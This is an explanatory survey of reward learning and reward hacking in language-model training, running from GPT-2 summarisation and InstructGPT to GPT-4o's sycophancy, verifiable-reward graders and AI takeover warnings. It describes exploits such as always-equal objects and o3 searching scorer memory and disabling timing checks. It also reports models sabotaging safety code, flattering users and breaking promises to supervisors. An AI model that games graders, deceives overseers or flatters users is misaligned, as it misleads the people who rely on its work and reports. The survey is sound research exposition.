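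The researchers told labelers to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to mark down copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and a labeler who looks for copying can check it quickly. The labels therefore rewarded copying, and the model learned to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) states that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own".

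The copied summaries were mostly accurate. The researchers checked each model's summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles, and the copying model was accurate on 26 and 29 of them, respectively. A model trained on human-written summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The labelers were right that the copied summaries were more truthful, but they weren't judging everything the researchers cared about, much like the contractors who valued hitting the ball in Pong over winning the point.

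Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training for summaries, which was supposed to catch such problems, but the new labels favored copying too. Collecting labels during training probably made things worse, because labels had to come back quickly and the researchers often discovered poor labeling only after a training run had ended. They planned to collect future labels in large batches and keep the reward model fixed between batches.

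### A reversed sign

A change to the team's code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also affected the drift penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while it was trained toward the lowest possible ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when it was continuing an innocent passage.

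The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeler stop a training run, as Toyota lets workers stop an assembly line.

The model maximized exactly the number the program gave it, so it did not exploit anything. Even when a reward comes from human judgments, somebody has to write the code that computes it, and one wrong sign in that code can undo the effect of thousands of careful ratings.

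### Human approval falls as the score rises

A year later, part of the same team returned to Reddit summaries, using larger models and supervising the labeling more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often their judgments matched the researchers'. Labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

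The results were much better. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those the Reddit users had written 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The new summaries also copied far less. Some of the advantage came from length, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a model with 6.7 billion parameters to the Reddit users' summaries about 65 percent of the time.

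Stiennon and colleagues then deliberately overtrained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using weaker and weaker drift penalties. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. At first, people liked the summaries more as the predicted reward rose. Then their approval fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the summaries that the reward model scored highest were the ones people liked least. Ibarz and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with frozen reward models in Atari, though they measured it by the game's score instead of human judgment.

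The paper prints summaries from a policy whose KL divergence had reached 250. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimized summary of his post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a plea for help. Others in the sample follow nearly the same template, with three question marks in the middle and "pls" near the end, whether the post is about a landlord, a roommate or a broken fridge. Each still conveys roughly what its post was about, which may be part of why the reward model scored them so highly.

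Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE in the same way. They had a model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post, kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on a reward model, and asked people to judge it. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

Few experiments compare a hand-written measure with a learned one so directly, and this one clearly favors the learned reward. Both failed when the researchers optimized the model against them enough, but the model improved more under the learned reward before that happened. However, the experiment tested only one formula, ROUGE, which was designed to evaluate summaries, not to train models. A formula written for training might have kept improving the model for longer.

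### What InstructGPT gained

In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to the varied requests that customers were sending to its models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked four to nine of the resulting model's answers to each request. The rest of the training followed the earlier method, including the drift penalty. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

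People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25 percent fewer toxic texts than GPT-3, but it was no less biased on two standard tests.

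The example answers account for part of this improvement. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of comparisons against a model trained only on those examples, so the human rankings added a lot beyond what the examples did.

InstructGPT also beat two versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on public collections of language tasks, winning 78 and 79 percent of comparisons. The researchers note that such collections favor tasks that a program can easily grade, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up about 18 percent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. This result supports learning rewards from people more strongly than any of the game exploits do, because it concerns work that people wanted done and nobody knows how to write the reward for that work as code.

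The preferences came from a small group. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with their labelers and researchers, not with human values in general. Labelers who had not contributed to the training preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned one group's quirks. But the original labelers agreed with each other on only about 73 percent of comparisons.

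### Measuring overoptimization

The 2020 experiment showed that approval rises and then falls, but human labels were too expensive to map the curve in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimized against the smaller models and measured how the true score changed.

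One way to optimize is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this method has a simple formula:

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For the best of 1,000 answers, it is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9. The other method was PPO without a drift penalty. With d for the square root of the divergence, the true scores closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

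The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β has nothing to do with the one in the drift penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. For the best of n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | True score |
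|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n sampling after looking at data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Because the formula predicted the later results, it is much more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

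The curve is smooth only when the scores are averaged over many questions, and results for individual questions are messier. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer out of 10 that the small reward model scored highest was "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, and its true score was −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a fairly sensible answer about potholes, with a true score of 0.55.

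Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If the small reward model's score were the true score plus normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still raise the true score, but more slowly than the model's score, and half as fast if signal and noise were equal. Gao and colleagues think that the reward model mostly fails on unfamiliar text. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, it may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer. They had seen models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

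Reward models were harder to exploit when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. For any given divergence, the true score was the same with the drift penalty as without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If the result holds more widely, the penalty limits exploitation of the reward model without improving the model itself.

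Fresh labels should help more. If researchers split training into k rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh labels before each, the formula predicts a gain of β·d·ln k in the true score, or about 1.39·β·d for four rounds. This fits what Ibarz and colleagues found about continued feedback in Atari, but Gao and colleagues derived the prediction from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

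*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The language model GPT-4 judged the outputs, and the PPO formula fitted these results well too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons, which is what someone deciding how many labels to buy would most want to know.

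Gao and colleagues measured only the gap between a reward model and its labels, which were correct by definition. When real people provide the labels, there is a second gap, between what the labels reward and what people want. The researchers say their experiment doesn't capture this second gap, and they give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

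That second gap probably caused OpenAI's best-known failure with human approval. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The usual term for this is sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

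OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, April 27, and started restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It explained what had happened in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this to too much attention to short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the details.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. According to OpenAI, the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

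An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of 10 percent, the honest answer wins, 0.77 to 0.63. At 40 percent, the flattering one wins, 0.72 to 0.68. Neither signal has changed, and the thumbs data may accurately record what users liked.

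More thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would not have fixed the problem, because users click right after reading an answer, before they can know whether the advice was good. Contractors judging short Atari clips had a similar difficulty.

The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and gives no measurements of sycophancy with and without the thumbs signal. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed to the sycophancy.

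OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem for a similar reason. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged the model in that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by users' preferences, the same kind of approval used in training, so a flattering model would be expected to pass. OpenAI had no independent measure of success, as it had with games won in Dota 2.

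Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the numbers were good. It later called this the wrong decision. People were able to recognize the bad behaviour, which is consistent with the argument for human judgment. The testers knew what OpenAI wanted from the model and had talked to it at length, but the company gave their impressions less weight than a large number of quick clicks.

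OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Most of these changes concern the decision to release a model. For training, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, but it takes much longer to measure, and it may still reward flattery if users enjoy being flattered.

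## Automatic grading in language-model training, 2024 to 2026

By April 2025, when rewards based on users' thumbs-up clicks helped make GPT-4o's responses too flattering, the leading developers had already moved much of their training to another kind of reward. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they trained "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before answering, largely on problems whose answers a program can check. The program is called an automatic grader, and the approach, which is a return to hand-written rewards, is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

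### Why programs took over the grading

In 2017, people took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips. Judging a page of mathematics takes a person far longer, but a program can check a final number against an answer key almost instantly, and a training run can repeat that check millions of times.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave a second reason in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It avoided neural reward models because it had found that they may lead to reward hacking in large training runs, and because retraining them takes extra resources. Instead, its R1-Zero model put each final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a program could compare it with the known result. For programming problems, the grader ran the model's code on test cases. Training with only these checks and a reward for correct formatting raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest from 15.6 to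 71.0 percent.

DeepSeek considered the learned reward easier to exploit than the written one, which reverses the 2016 argument. A written reward makes sense where a program can check the result exactly, as with winning in Dota 2. But these graders check only the result, so a correct number reached by faulty reasoning earns the full reward. Unit tests, which run code on a few inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, check only part of the result.

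### Four programs that pass the same tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The grader tries the lists (3, 1, 2), (5, 9) and (4), and gives a reward of 1 if the function returns 3, 9 and 4. All four of these programs earn it:

| What the program does | Does it solve the task? |
|---|---|
| Goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far | Yes |
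| Does the same, but starts from zero | No, it returns 0 if every number is negative |
| Looks up the three expected answers in a stored table | No, it fails on any other list |
| Returns an object defined as equal to everything | No, it never looks at the list |

The second program has an ordinary bug, and the last two are exploits. More tests would catch the bug and the stored table, but not the last program, because Python lets programmers decide what "equal" means for their own objects. That flaw is in the software around the test, much like the flaw that let the Sonic agent slip through a wall.

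The blog post *reward hacking* describes 250 programming puzzles on which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b passed a checker by exploiting Python, although the prompt asked for a correct, efficient implementation. Some of the puzzles may be impossible to pass without an exploit because their checkers contain bugs.

Like the boat's score, the tests count something that usually accompanies the goal. But circling earned the boat more than finishing, while an honest program here earns exactly as much as an exploit. On hard problems, exploits can still win. In the training method that DeepSeek used, the model writes several answers to each problem, and each answer's reward r is compared with the rest of the group:

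$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model makes seven honest attempts and one that exploits the test, and only the exploit and one honest attempt pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the exploit and the honest success each get an A of 1.73, while the six failures each get −0.58. The seven honest attempts therefore average −0.25. If all eight attempts had passed, every A would be zero and training would favour neither approach.

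### Reward hacking in METR's tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes) in June 2025. OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in about 30 percent of attempts on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, compared with under 1 percent on a larger and more varied set of tasks. One likely reason is that models could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench.

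One task was to make a program run faster. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

METR was testing these models, not training them, so o3 received no training reward for the hacks. It probably learned to hack during training on similar tasks, but the tests can't confirm that.

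*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* independently tested o3 on one task, which was to speed up a script that trains a model. o3 hacked the task in all 10 runs, writing in one of them that "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". METR had found that changing the prompt made little difference, but when the reproduction clarified the instructions, on the suspicion that o3 had misunderstood the task, hacking fell to 3 runs out of 10. Ten runs is a small sample, but ambiguity evidently accounts for some, though not all, of the hacking.

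The problem persists in newer models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

### What else a model learns from hacking

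In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a flawed reward can change a language model's behavior well beyond the tasks being graded, whereas the boat's circling was confined to its game. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues took a model that had not yet had safety training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as using the always-equal object or ending the program early with a signal that the grader counted as success. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to be vulnerable to these tricks.

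The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on tests unrelated to programming puzzles, and it showed two harmful behaviours that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers involved reasoning about hiding harmful aims. When they had it work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

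Further training on human preferences, using ordinary chat requests, made the model behave well in chats, but much of its misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks worked better. It still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. What the model learned therefore seems to depend on whether the cheating was presented as forbidden. Højmark and colleagues caution that this remedy is only partial and can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

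The researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where they worked, which made the effect more likely. The study shows what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it does so in a normal training run.

### Siding with the grader

A model can do good work because its developers intend it or because the grader rewards it. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two reasons by training copies of a model on false information about what the developers intended and what the grader rewarded.

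The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python and another authority prefers a different one. The styles differed only in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model read these documents, and a second copy read versions with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the other authority's. The researchers included a second authority because, in early trials with only one, models had inferred that everyone else wanted the same style.

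The researchers applied this method to four stages of a single o3 training run, all before any safety training, and made 36 copies of the model at each stage. The grader's influence grew during training in conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

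In a test with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one run that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" in its reasoning, then went ahead with the deception.

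The 87 percent rate is less surprising than it looks because the late model broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents. The 9 percent rate is more informative because the model became honest when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A test in which the model was asked to falsify reports showed the same pattern.

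Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on unit tests until they learned to edit the test files. On one measure of coding style, this training increased the grader's influence from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The study compared each model with its unmodified original, so this is good evidence that learning to cheat on tests makes a model more responsive to graders in general.

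The o3 result comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reported a failed replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with automatic graders. The replication was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents need more work. Still, the effect evidently doesn't appear in every model trained this way.

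### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) the day before. In it, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model.

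As a hypothetical example, suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.1, and there are 100 rounds. In a single environment, the odds of a trick specific to that environment and of the general strategy of working out what the grader checks both grow for 100 rounds, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the rounds are split evenly among ten environments, the odds of each specific trick grow for only 10 rounds, or 2.6-fold. The general strategy works in every environment, so its odds grow for all 100 rounds, or almost 14,000-fold. It would overtake the tricks even if its initial odds were 5,000 times lower.

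Designers usually vary the settings to expose a bad proxy, because a strategy that works by accident in one setting fails in the next. But a model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward can succeed in every setting, so variety alone won't remove reward-seeking and may encourage it.

Traits can also spread without earning anything. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let z mark whether an answer has the trait, and w be the factor by which training changes that answer's probability. The trait's average frequency then changes by:

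$$\bar z_{\text{new}} - \bar z_{\text{old}} = \text{Cov}(w, z)$$

Suppose a model has eight equally likely answers, two of which pass. Training doubles the probability of each passing answer and cuts the probability of each failing one by a third. If both passing answers and two of the failing ones begin with a comment, the chance that an answer begins with a comment rises from 50 to 67 percent, even though comments don't affect the grade. In the paper's simulation, a trait that didn't affect the reward increased when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality and decreased when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in none of the answers could not spread.

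### Putting judgment back into the grader

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, compared three ways to detect it: extra tests that the agent never sees, a check for edited test files, and a language model that judges the solution. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little. A grader with such a judge could withhold the reward from the stored table and the always-equal object. Borderline cases are harder to judge. A judge that stays fixed during training is also a learned reward, which the model being trained can optimize against.

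For work that no test can check, developers have turned to rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with a weight w, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one (c = 1) or not (c = 0):

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on medical questions by scoring its answers against weighted criteria. For example, if an answer about chest pain should tell the patient to call an ambulance (weight 5), ask about allergies (3) and use plain language (2), an answer that does only the first two scores 0.8. The trained model scored up to about 30 percent higher on HealthBench, a test built from doctors' criteria, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. HealthBench also uses rubrics scored by a language model, so the result may overstate the method's advantage.

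Rubrics combine the two approaches that the 2016 argument contrasted. People write the goal down, as the researchers did for the contractors on Enduro, but in language that leaves room for interpretation. A rubric can also omit something important, as in the broken vase example. An answer that meets all three criteria but recommends a dangerous dose still scores 1.0.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had to patch its rubrics much as OpenAI patched hide-and-seek. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), two of the rubric rules exist to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user, and the other explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot warns that its criteria may still favour answers that sound confident when the question is ambiguous.

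Training with a better grader improves the behaviour the grader measures, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned to do the task or to satisfy the grader, because the two look more alike as the grader improves.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 preference paper, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened by warning that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, and called this his most important sentence. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. He considers this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

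*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, regard training on human ratings, Christiano's own method, as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people. They also said that models are learning to game the grading. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

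The experiments with o3 support that last claim, but not an estimate of about 50 percent, which also depends on how fast AI improves, whether governments slow it down, and what a reward-seeking system would do with far greater abilities. The estimate is the personal judgment of someone who has worked on the problem for more than a decade and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

In an interview the following week, summarized in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said he expects fixes for reward hacks and better graders to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control, and he hopes AI systems will work out a solution.
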